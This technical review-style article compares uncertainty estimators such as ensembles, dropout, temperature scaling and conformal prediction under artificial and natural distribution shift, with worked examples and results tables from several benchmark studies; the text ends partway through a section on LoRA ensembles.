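# Uncertainty estimators under real distribution shift in tabular, text, audio and sensor data

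## Estimators, scores and kinds of shift

An uncertainty estimator gives each of a model's predictions a probability, variance, interval or score that indicates how likely or how large an error is. Engineers use these estimates to decide which predictions a machine may act on and which a person should check first. Researchers developed and compared most of the methods on small sets of images, often after adding blur or noise. Tables, text, audio and sensor signals change in other ways, such as when a hospital adopts new equipment, a service gains users in another country, or a year passes, so a ranking of methods based on blurred images may not hold for them.

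In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. They trained it on patients of one American hospital and applied it to patients of another. Hospitals differ in what they measure and how often, so some of the new records lay far from anything in the training data. COMPOSER therefore compares each record with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients before it computes a risk. If the record resembles neither group closely enough, it outputs "indeterminate".

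Across all patient groups, COMPOSER rejected roughly 20% of the time windows of non-septic patients and 8% of those of septic patients. In the second hospital's intensive care unit, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a plain neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is slightly under one false alarm an hour instead of about six. Rejection may not account for the whole difference, because COMPOSER also has an input stage designed to handle missing measurements. The developers concede that it is not obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate patient. Patients whom COMPOSER accepts and scores can also be doubtful cases. When a score falls in a band of high uncertainty, the system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* uses a language model to weigh 19 possible diagnoses, while still rejecting unfamiliar records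 in a separate step. These steps help only if the uncertainty still tracks the errors in the second hospital.

### How each estimator works

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each possible label. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one, and the largest is the softmax confidence. It is the natural baseline because it requires no extra computation. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark on images, text and advertising data, calls it the "vanilla" method.

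Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers z by a constant T before the softmax step:

p(k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The user chooses the T that makes the true labels of held-out examples as probable as possible. In *AI-Assisted Nutrition Estimation and Exercise Support for Integrated Lifestyle Management*, a study with images in 40 categories, fitting T on 400 such examples gave 1.24, a mild correction of overconfidence. Rescaling by T never changes the predicted label. It also preserves the order of the cases by confidence when there are two labels, but can change it slightly when there are more. For a model that predicts a quantity, the equivalent method multiplies every predicted variance by one constant.

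Several other estimators are based on Bayes' theorem. Training normally yields one setting of a network's weights, although many settings would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian approach assigns each setting a probability given the training data (the posterior) and averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by these probabilities. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compares the usual approximations.

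Variational inference fits a simple distribution over the weights, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight, to the posterior during training. Since the posterior is unknown, training instead maximises the evidence lower bound, which is the expected log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The plain version, Bayes By Backprop, took 5.7 times as long as ordinary training on a satellite-image task. Variants add a low-rank correction (rank-1 variational inference), use the curvature of the objective (iVON), or train several networks that repel one another (SVGD). To save time, researchers often apply the method to the last layer only.

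After ordinary training, the Laplace approximation places a Gaussian around the trained weights, wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. The common last-layer form needs one more pass over the training data.

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves copies of the weights at intervals during the last part of training and fits a Gaussian to them. It then draws several sets of weights from that Gaussian and averages their predictions. Seligmann and colleagues measured training times up to 1.5 times as long as usual, and the copies also take up storage.

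Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using dropout, which many networks already include. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. If dropout stays on at prediction time, repeated runs on the same input give different answers. Their mean is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. Critics dispute that this is properly Bayesian, but it takes little compute and is still widely used.

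A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, typically five to ten, trained separately from different random starting points. Its inventors presented it as a competitor to Bayesian methods, but Seligmann and colleagues count it as one, arguing that its members sample different regions of the posterior. Training compute rises in proportion to the number of members. Ensembles can also be built from the other approximations, as in MultiSWAG, which is an ensemble of SWAG models.

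On tabular data, gradient boosting often outperforms neural networks. It adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the sum so far. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) train several such models on different random subsamples, or with noise in the gradients, and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. They also propose a "virtual ensemble", which cuts off a single boosted model at different numbers of trees and treats the shortened versions as ensemble members, so prediction takes no longer than with one model.

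Conformal prediction leaves the model alone and works with its errors on held-out data. For a classifier the usual procedure is as follows:

1. For each held-out example, compute one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. Sort these scores and pick a high one as the threshold q. With 400 examples and a target of 90%, it is the 361st smallest (401 × 0.9, rounded up).
3. For a new case, output every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

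Cases the model is unsure about get long lists of labels. For a model that predicts a quantity, the score can be the absolute error, and the output is then an interval of the prediction plus or minus q. If the held-out and new data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the list or interval contains the truth at least 90% of the time, averaged over cases. A change of hospital generally breaks this condition. COMPOSER also compares new cases with held-out examples, but does so to reject unfamiliar patients.

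### Total and knowledge uncertainty

A prediction may be uncertain because the outcome itself is noisy (data or aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model had too little similar training data (knowledge or epistemic uncertainty). More data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose that an ensemble has M members and that member m predicts a Gaussian with mean μₘ and variance σₘ². Let μ̄ be the average of the means. Malinin and colleagues split the total variance like this:

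total = (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)² + (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²

The first term is knowledge uncertainty, the second the expected data uncertainty.

If three ensemble members forecast temperatures of 10, 12 and 14 degrees, each with variance 1, their disagreement contributes (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67 and the noise contributes 1, so the total variance is 3.67. Three members that all forecast 12 degrees with variance 3.67 have the same total, but their knowledge uncertainty is zero.

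For classifiers, entropy replaces variance. The score is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes that this difference is large when members disagree and vanishes when they agree. However, members can also agree on inputs that they all handle badly, so agreement doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction.

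When two ensemble members predict the same mean but very different spreads, the first term of the variance split is zero even though they disagree about the outcome. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) therefore recommends the entropy version as a complement. Most regression studies still use variances because the entropy of an ensemble's average is hard to compute for continuous outcomes. Another limitation is that variances depend on the scale of the predictions, which may differ between familiar and shifted data.

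Whether total or knowledge uncertainty is more useful depends on the task. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) tested a deep ensemble of ten networks on seven tables. It measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Total uncertainty reached 0.798 and knowledge uncertainty 0.748. When the task was to tell held-out groups of people or things from familiar ones, knowledge uncertainty did better, at 0.579 against 0.506 for total uncertainty, but a simple distance to the nearest training examples beat both at 0.639. A study that finds an estimator "best" should therefore be read with the quantity and the task in mind.

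### Scores for an estimator

Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11 and one of 0.01 gives 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less heavily. It is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Both also combine accuracy with calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Ovadia and colleagues note that the Brier score responds little to the probabilities of rare events.

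Calibration is narrower. A model is calibrated if, among all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N predictions into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in group k. ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A model that assigns every patient the overall frequency of the disease has perfect calibration but doesn't help the doctor distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the predictions.

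The signed calibration error of Seligmann and colleagues leaves out the absolute value, so the grouping of predictions no longer affects the result, which equals overall accuracy minus average confidence. A negative score means the model is overconfident on average, and a positive score means it is underconfident. Overconfidence on some cases can hide underconfidence on others. Seligmann and colleagues report that this seldom happened with their models, which mostly erred in one direction throughout, but they give both the signed and unsigned errors.

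For predicted quantities, the counterpart is interval coverage, the share of true values that fall inside intervals of a stated level, such as 90%. One can average the gap between stated and observed coverage over several levels. Very wide intervals can easily reach the stated coverage, so interval width should be reported too. In medical papers, "coverage" has a second meaning. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* uses it for the share of cases that receive an automated answer, and recommends reporting that share alongside performance on those cases.

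A retention curve shows how much error remains as an analyst hands predictions to an expert who is always right, starting with the most uncertain. The area under the curve is the R-AUC, and lower is better. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a main score of its benchmark but notes a weakness, which is that a model can improve its R-AUC by making fewer errors as well as by ranking them better. When most errors are of similar size, the first effect can far outweigh the second. The paper therefore adds a version that classes each prediction as acceptable or not, for example by whether a predicted temperature is within one degree, and measures how well the uncertainty separates the two groups.

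### Good calibration, poor ranking

Take ten patients and two models that make the same ten yes-or-no predictions, seven right and three wrong. Only the confidences differ.

| Patients | Prediction | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 6 to 8 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Model A is right in four of the five cases with confidence 0.80 and three of the five with confidence 0.60, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B has an average confidence of nearly 98% but an accuracy of only 70%. A doctor with time to review three patients would still prefer model B, because its three least confident predictions are its three errors. With model A, the doctor would have to pick three of the five patients at 0.60, which would find 1.2 errors on average and always miss the error on patient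 5.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal groups | 0.00 | 0.28 | A |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.27 | A |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.59 | 0.91 | A |
| AUROC for errors | 0.62 | 1.00 | B |
| R-AUC | 0.125 | 0.045 | B |

Referring patients in random order would give an R-AUC of 0.15, so model A is hardly better than random. Recalibration that maps equal confidences to equal confidences cannot help it, because patient 5 would stay tied with patients 1 to 4. Model B is easier to repair, because isotonic calibration, which fits a rising step function to held-out data, could learn that predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are probably wrong here.

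Even in less extreme cases, two studies may rank the same estimators differently only because one used ECE and the other R-AUC. A user who refers every case below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.7, needs both calibration and ranking. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, warns against assuming that one cut-off will work in every setting.

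### Kinds of shift

Here x denotes the inputs, such as a patient's measurements, and y denotes the outcome. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of x and y differs between training and use. Textbooks distinguish three pure cases by which part of this distribution stays fixed.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, and the relation of outcome to input stays the same. The second hospital treats older patients, but a patient with given measurements has the same risk in both places.
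- Label shift: the outcomes change in frequency, and the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. The second hospital sees more sepsis, and septic patients look alike in both.
- Concept shift: the relation between inputs and outcome changes. The second hospital applies another definition of sepsis, so the same record gets a different label.

Label shift alone can make a calibrated model miscalibrated. If 10% of patients in the first hospital have the disease and 20% in the second, every patient's odds of disease rise by a factor of 2.25, and a predicted risk of 20% should be 36%. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that calibration needs checking in the population where the model will be used. Real changes usually mix the three kinds of shift, and the mixture affects comparisons between estimators because they respond differently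 to each kind.

The scheme does not cover inputs that fit none of the labels a model can output, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Researchers call the task of flagging such inputs with an estimator out-of-distribution detection, but they often use the same term for flagging any input from a shifted source.

Shifts can also be divided by whether the experimenter caused them. In a synthetic shift, the experimenter alters the data. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, rotated, blurred and otherwise distorted images, and found that deep ensembles held their calibration best on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 as the distortion grew. A natural shift arises without the experimenter, through a new hospital, device, user group or year. Synthetic shifts let the experimenter control the type and strength of the change, but natural shifts contain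 the mixture of changes found in deployment, usually without a record of what changed.

Many studies fall in between because they split real records artificially. Bouvier and colleagues trained an income model on men and tested it on women, and held out the students from a bank's customer table. They also deleted the column they had used for the split. These splits are artificial because, for example, few banks would train a model on everyone except students. *Shifts* is closer to natural shift. It trained weather models on data from September to early April in tropical, dry and mild climates, and tested them on data from May to July in snowy and polar climates. Forecasting services do have to make predictions for new seasons and regions with little data, but the researchers picked a combination they expected to be hard.

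The choice of what to hold out can also mislead readers about why accuracy drops. In Camelyon17, a data set of hospital tissue images, accuracy drops sharply on the held-out hospital. Seligmann and colleagues traced most of the drop to batch normalisation, a network component that rescales signals with averages stored from training. The gap closed when they used the current batch's averages instead. A ranking of estimators on that data set would therefore have partly reflected how each network handled batch normalisation. A reasonable test for a split of real data is whether a user of the model could have met the same division in practice, with the same information missing.

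### Measuring whether a ranking transfers

Ranking transfer is how closely the ranking of estimators on one test matches their ranking on another. Kendall's tau measures this as the number of estimator pairs ranked in the same order on both tests, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

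For example, five estimators might rank A, B, C, D, E on images and C, A, B, E, D on a tabular dataset. Of the ten pairs, seven keep their order and three reverse (A and C, B and C, D and E), so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

A tau of 0.4 is weak evidence that anything carried over. If the second order of the five estimators were random, tau would be at least this far from zero, in either direction, for 58 of the 120 possible orders, or 48% of the time. Even a tau of 0.8, with only one pair reversed, has a two-sided probability of 10/120, or 8.3%, which misses the customary 5% level. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of estimators, without ties.

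| Estimators | Pairs | Most reversed pairs allowed at 5%, two-sided | Lowest significant tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | none is enough | not attainable |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 15 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 28 | 5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 45 | 11 | 0.51 |

A study of four or five estimators on one data set is therefore weak evidence about whether their order carries over, whether tau is low or as high as 0.8. Tau also gives a swap between two nearly equal estimators the same weight as one between the best and the worst, so the size of the differences should be reported too. In the benchmark of Bouvier and colleagues, no method clearly beat the others, and the plain confidence of the underlying model found errors about as well. They ask for more data sets before anyone ranks the methods. Several tests that agree on the order of the same two estimators are better evidence than one long ranking, if they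 use the same score and do not all draw on the same data.

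## Controlled tests with artificial corruption

The ranking of uncertainty estimators that may not hold under real shift comes from one type of experiment, in which researchers train several models on clean data, corrupt the test data by known amounts, and record how accuracy and calibration change. Ovadia and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2019. The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still calls it the "canonical demonstration" that ensembles degrade the least as the shift grows.

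### The construction of CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 set aside for testing. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created CIFAR-10-C by applying a series of image filters to these test photographs. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 of the filters at five intensities each, for a total of 80 corrupted copies of the test set, or 800,000 images. ImageNet-C applies the same filters to the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

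Each filter imitates a condition that can affect a camera's images. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, match brightness changes to daylight, Gaussian noise to dim rooms and defocus blur to a badly focused lens. The number of filters varies between papers, so two results reported on CIFAR-10-C may come from different images. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), for example, averages its results over 19 filters.

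A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the experimenter can keep the old labels instead of paying for new ones. The experimenter tests every estimator on the same photographs, and comparing results across the five intensities shows whether a gap between two estimators widens as the damage increases. This control limits the design to covariate shift. An average over the 80 copies also gives fog and pixelation the same weight, whether or not a user will ever encounter either. The filters change pixels, whereas a new hospital or a new year changes which people and things appear in the data.

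### The ranking on images

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven estimators: plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. They used a 20-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They trained and calibrated every model only on uncorrupted images.

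On mildly damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, the methods differed little in expected calibration error (ECE). Over the 80 damaged copies, the lower quartile of ECE was 0.022 for temperature scaling, 0.031 for the ensembles and 0.057 for plain confidence. The upper quartile, which reflects the harsher corruptions, was 0.180 for temperature scaling, 0.110 for the ensembles and 0.288 for plain confidence. A single T fitted on clean photographs removes only the amount of overconfidence found on those photographs, and there is more of it on damaged ones.

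Ensembles also had the highest accuracy under corruption, which improves their Brier score regardless of calibration. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensembles' size explained their lead by doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, and found no improvement under medium or strong corruption. This rules out one simple explanation, but a network twice as wide still uses less compute than ten networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls for comparisons at equal compute for this reason. Ovadia and colleagues also found that five members gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 were slightly better.

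The order was different on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved sideways. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered digits but by far the best Brier score on the heavily shifted ones, because it was rarely both confident and wrong. To get it working on CIFAR-10, they partly rebuilt the network, using variational weights in only one layer of each block and removing batch normalisation. It then came third by median Brier score, at 0.363, behind ensembles at 0.299 and dropout at 0.349. They give no result for it on ImageNet, where they found it hard to get working. They warn that the order on MNIST does not reflect the order on other datasets.

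### Text, bacteria and advertising

The same paper contains three tests without images, and people who expect the ranking to hold outside images often lean on them.

For text, Ovadia and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from 20 discussion groups. They trained a small recurrent network to sort messages from the ten even-numbered groups and used the ten odd-numbered groups as shifted data. The network could output only the ten labels it was trained on, so every answer it gave on the shifted messages was wrong, and a good estimator could only lower its confidence. Only ensembles were consistently more uncertain on the shifted messages. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty, and the two last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than the plain network. The experiment tests whether estimators detect unfamiliar topics, but not whether 80% confidence still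 means 80% accuracy when known topics appear in another style or come from other writers.

The test on bacterial DNA has the same form. The networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on a mix of those classes and 60 others. Ensembles again performed best, followed by dropout. Even so, fewer than 65% of the best method's predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

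The advertising test is the only one of the three with both a graded shift and valid labels. Each of the 37 million rows in the Criteo data set describes an advertisement shown to a user, using 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the model predicts whether the user will click. Ovadia and colleagues replaced each categorical entry with a random token with some probability, which they raised in steps. They wanted to imitate "coarsely" how tokens appear and disappear over time. In a real log, though, tokens would tend to disappear together, as when a campaign ends, and many others would stay the same. Users' clicking habits may also change, which random replacement cannot reproduce.

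Ensembles had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout overtook them above 60% randomisation. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate likely from unlikely clicks. Ensembles lost that ability faster than the other methods, and at high randomisation their better calibration no longer made up for it. Temperature scaling, with T fitted on clean data, had a worse Brier score than no correction. Full variational inference trained so badly that its Brier score was 0.512 at every quartile, far behind the rest.

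The table gives the median scores over all corrupted versions of each data set (lower is better). It leaves out full variational inference, which has no ImageNet result.

| Estimator | Brier, CIFAR-10 | Brier, ImageNet | Brier, Criteo | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.100 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.754 | 0.373 | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
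| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.726 | 0.391 | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.723 | 0.379 | 0.136 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.425 | 0.733 | 0.385 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.766 | 0.396 | 0.135 | 0.106 | 0.127 |

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that the relative order of the methods is "mostly consistent" apart from MNIST. By Brier score, ensembles come first and last-layer variational inference last on all three data sets, but the order of the other four methods varies. Dropout, for example, is second on CIFAR-10 and fifth on ImageNet. Two of the 15 pairs of methods change order between CIFAR-10 and Criteo (Kendall's tau 0.73), and four do between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (tau 0.47). With six methods, the agreement is significant at the 5% level only if no more than one pair is reversed, so chance can't be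 ruled out in either comparison.

The estimator rankings on CIFAR-10 and Criteo agree even less when measured by ECE, with tau dropping to 0.40, counting one tie. Dropout beats the ensembles narrowly on CIFAR-10 and clearly on Criteo, where the ensembles also do slightly worse than plain softmax confidence. Choosing an estimator for the advertising model by its ECE on images would have correctly favored dropout, but it would also have suggested that temperature scaling helps, which it does not on Criteo.

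The larger difficulty is that the researchers made all of these shifts themselves, by filtering pixels, withholding classes or scrambling tokens. Even a perfectly consistent order, with a perfect tau in this table, would show only that ensembles cope well with artificial shifts in several kinds of data. It would not show whether they also cope with shifts that nobody designed.

### Calibrating on corrupted images

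If temperature scaling fails because its T comes from clean data, an obvious remedy is to fit T on damaged data instead. Salvador and colleagues built two methods on this idea. Both need only the model's output probabilities. Surrogate adaptive calibration works like this:

1. Take labelled images that the model has not trained on, and make five further copies of the set by pixelating it at five intensities. With the clean original this gives six surrogate sets.
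2. Fit a separate temperature on each set. The labels are known, so this is ordinary temperature scaling done six times.
3. When new images without labels arrive, compute the model's average confidence on them.
4. Find the surrogate set with the closest average confidence and use its temperature.

The simpler version, surrogate temperature scaling, fits one temperature to the six sets pooled together and needs no images from the new source. The adaptive version needs some, but a random sample of 100 worked about as well as the full set.

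Both methods clearly beat ordinary temperature scaling on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, with the largest gains at high corruption intensities. Salvador and colleagues excluded pixelation from the test. They also excluded brightness, contrast and saturation, which the networks had been trained on. This was a fair test of whether calibration carries over from one kind of corruption to another.

On images without artificial corruption, the adaptive method's improvement over ordinary temperature scaling varied by dataset. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set for ImageNet, collected about a decade later by a procedure meant to match the original. On its main version, the adaptive method reduced ECE from 4.81% to 4.44%. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes, it reduced ECE from 16.09% to 10.71%.

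Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs and ordinary photographs. Salvador and colleagues trained on one style and tested on another, in all 12 combinations. The adaptive method had an average ECE of 14.32%, slightly worse than the 13.95% without correction. For the three models trained on art, its error was identical to that of ordinary temperature scaling, as it would be if step 4 had picked the clean set each time. These models had also trained on unlabelled images in the target style, which probably made them confident on that style without making them equally accurate. The method assumes that equal average confidence implies equal overconfidence, which seems to have been false here. The pooled version, which does not rely on this assumption, had a lower average ECE of 12.47%.

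A competing method, TransCal, weights the labelled examples by how much they resemble the new images. It had the lowest average ECE on Office-Home (11.25%) but the highest ECE of all six methods on ImageNet-Sketch (52.24%). Both shifts are natural changes of style, so the ranking of methods can also change between natural shifts.

A method tuned on corruptions has an advantage on any benchmark made of corruptions, because its score depends on how similar the two sets of filters are as well as on how good the method is. A related repair shows how misleading such scores can be. Salvador and colleagues cite Nado and others, who recomputed the averages in batch normalisation from the test images. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C but lowered it on ImageNet-V2.

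### Corruption scores and natural shift in images

Image researchers have far more naturally shifted test sets than those working with tables or sensors, so they could check directly whether scores on artificially corrupted data predict performance under natural shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. It measured accuracy, not uncertainty, so its evidence about uncertainty estimators is indirect.

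Their main tool is a correction for how good a model was to begin with. Better models on the ordinary test set are nearly always better on the shifted one. Among 78 standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve β through the standard models and define effective robustness as what a model achieves beyond it:

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

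Suppose models with 76% accuracy on the ordinary test usually reach 64% on the shifted one. A model that scores 76% and 66% then has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points. A model that scores 80% and 68% has none if models at 80% usually reach 68%, even though it is more accurate on the shifted test than the first model.

The correlation between robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was 0.24. For adversarial attacks, which use tiny computed pixel changes to fool the model, it was −0.05. Several models had large gains on corrupted images but none on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2. Taori and colleagues found no single corruption that predicted all the natural shifts. Brightness and Gaussian blur came closest to predicting the shifts in newly collected data sets, yet training on brightened or blurred images gave models no substantial robustness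 there. Only training on much larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and even this did not always work. At best, it cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. They also cite a similar result for text by Belinkov and Bisk, who found limited transfer between synthetic and natural replacements of single words.

Part of the lead that ensembles have in Brier score comes from higher accuracy, and a lead in ordinary accuracy carried over very reliably to new photographs. But the extra advantage that appears only as the corruption gets stronger is closer to effective robustness, which carried over badly.

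In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) asked whether a better choice of corruptions would help. They trained networks on each of 40 corruptions and counted two as overlapping if training on either one made a network more robust to the other. Clustering by overlap gave six groups, including blurs, spatial transformations, lighting changes and colour distortions. Across 21 models, the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 if they came from the same group and 0.10 if they came from different groups. A benchmark with four kinds of blur and one colour distortion therefore mostly measures robustness to blur.

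Laugros and colleagues then drew 1,000 benchmarks with three corruptions from each group and compared the models' loss of accuracy on these with their loss on five natural test sets. The mean correlation was 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P, an older collection of slightly altered image sequences. The advantage came from drawings, artistic renditions and a set of deliberately difficult photographs. On ImageNet-V2, their benchmarks had a lower correlation (0.785) than ImageNet-C (0.857) and ImageNet-P (0.920), and they could not explain why.

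Laugros and colleagues report much higher correlations than the 0.24 of Taori and colleagues, but the figures are not directly comparable. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy, without subtracting what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict, and test a tenth as many models. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves a lot of room for a ranking to change. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution, it would correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.54, with 23% of model pairs in the opposite order. At a correlation of 0.24, 42% of pairs would be in the opposite order, compared with 50% by chance.

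The closest evidence from images on uncertainty itself is *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* by Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023). They trained networks to predict a number from an image and an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The methods included conformal prediction, networks that output a Gaussian, networks that output quantiles, and ensembles of five networks. They adjusted every method until its coverage on validation data was exactly 90%.

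On synthetic microscope images, where the task is to count cells, coverage stayed near 90% for all the methods when training and test images had the same range of counts. When the training images had 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, coverage fell sharply, to about 59% for the ensemble of Gaussian networks. Coverage also fell step by step as the range of counts in the training images narrowed, much as calibration worsens with corruption intensity on CIFAR-10-C.

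The real images came with shifts of very different origin, and no method reached 90% on any of them:

| Task | Training data | Test data | Coverage of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images | some African countries | other African countries | 82% to 89% |
| Size of brain tumours | some scans | other scans of the same collection | 82% to 89% |
| Size of skin lesions | Austria | Australia | about 82% at best |
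| Area of buildings from the air | two American cities | a rural European area | about 81% at best |
| Volume of the heart's left chamber | heart contracted | heart filled | 60% to 80% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | two collections | a third, from other hospitals | 55% to 70% for most methods |

The heart images are real, but a clinic would not encounter this shift, because no one would train a model only on contracted hearts. The skin and tissue images are closer to clinical practice, and coverage was poor there too. Declining to predict for images flagged as unlike the training data helped, but in many cases the remaining intervals were still too narrow.

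The two kinds of ensemble performed best on the real data across coverage, interval width and size of error, just as ensembles had ranked first in the corruption tests. A user could therefore have relied on the earlier ranking to choose the better of two estimators in this study, but could not have relied on any of the methods for intervals with the stated 90% coverage.

Much smaller natural changes can push coverage below the guaranteed level. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain new, uncorrupted photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) calibrated conformal prediction on the original images with a coverage target of 80%. The prediction sets contained the correct label for 66% of CIFAR-10.1 images and 64% of CIFAR-10.2 images. Calibrating on labelled images from the new collections brought coverage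 back to about 80%, and the average set grew from 0.89 labels to 1.35 for CIFAR-10.1 and 1.48 for CIFAR-10.2.

### Later tests of the ranking

Researchers have repeated the original experiment with newer networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) follows the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C at the highest intensity, with four ensemble members and four dropout passes. Its results for the single network, dropout and the deep ensemble closely match those from 2019. The title refers to a cheaper kind of ensemble, BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights and differ only by small multipliers. (On tables under an artificial shift, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found it equal to or better than a deep ensemble on some scores.)

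Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have also replaced convolutional networks in much image work. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), a deep ensemble had the best average accuracy on ImageNet-C, 57.1% against 53.5% for a single network. An ensemble made by removing different parts of one transformer had nearly the same Brier score as the deep ensemble, so the gain may not require independent training.

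The clearest departure from the 2019 ranking involves pretrained transformers. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weights and trains only small matrices added to them. *LoRA-Ensemble* compared a single LoRA network, an ensemble of 16 sets of LoRA matrices on a shared base, and a conventional ensemble of 16 fully trained copies.

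| Method, on undamaged CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 0.370 |
| Dropout | 77.1% | 0.055 | 0.336 |
| Conventional ensemble | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.284 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.286 |
| LoRA ensemble | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.253 |

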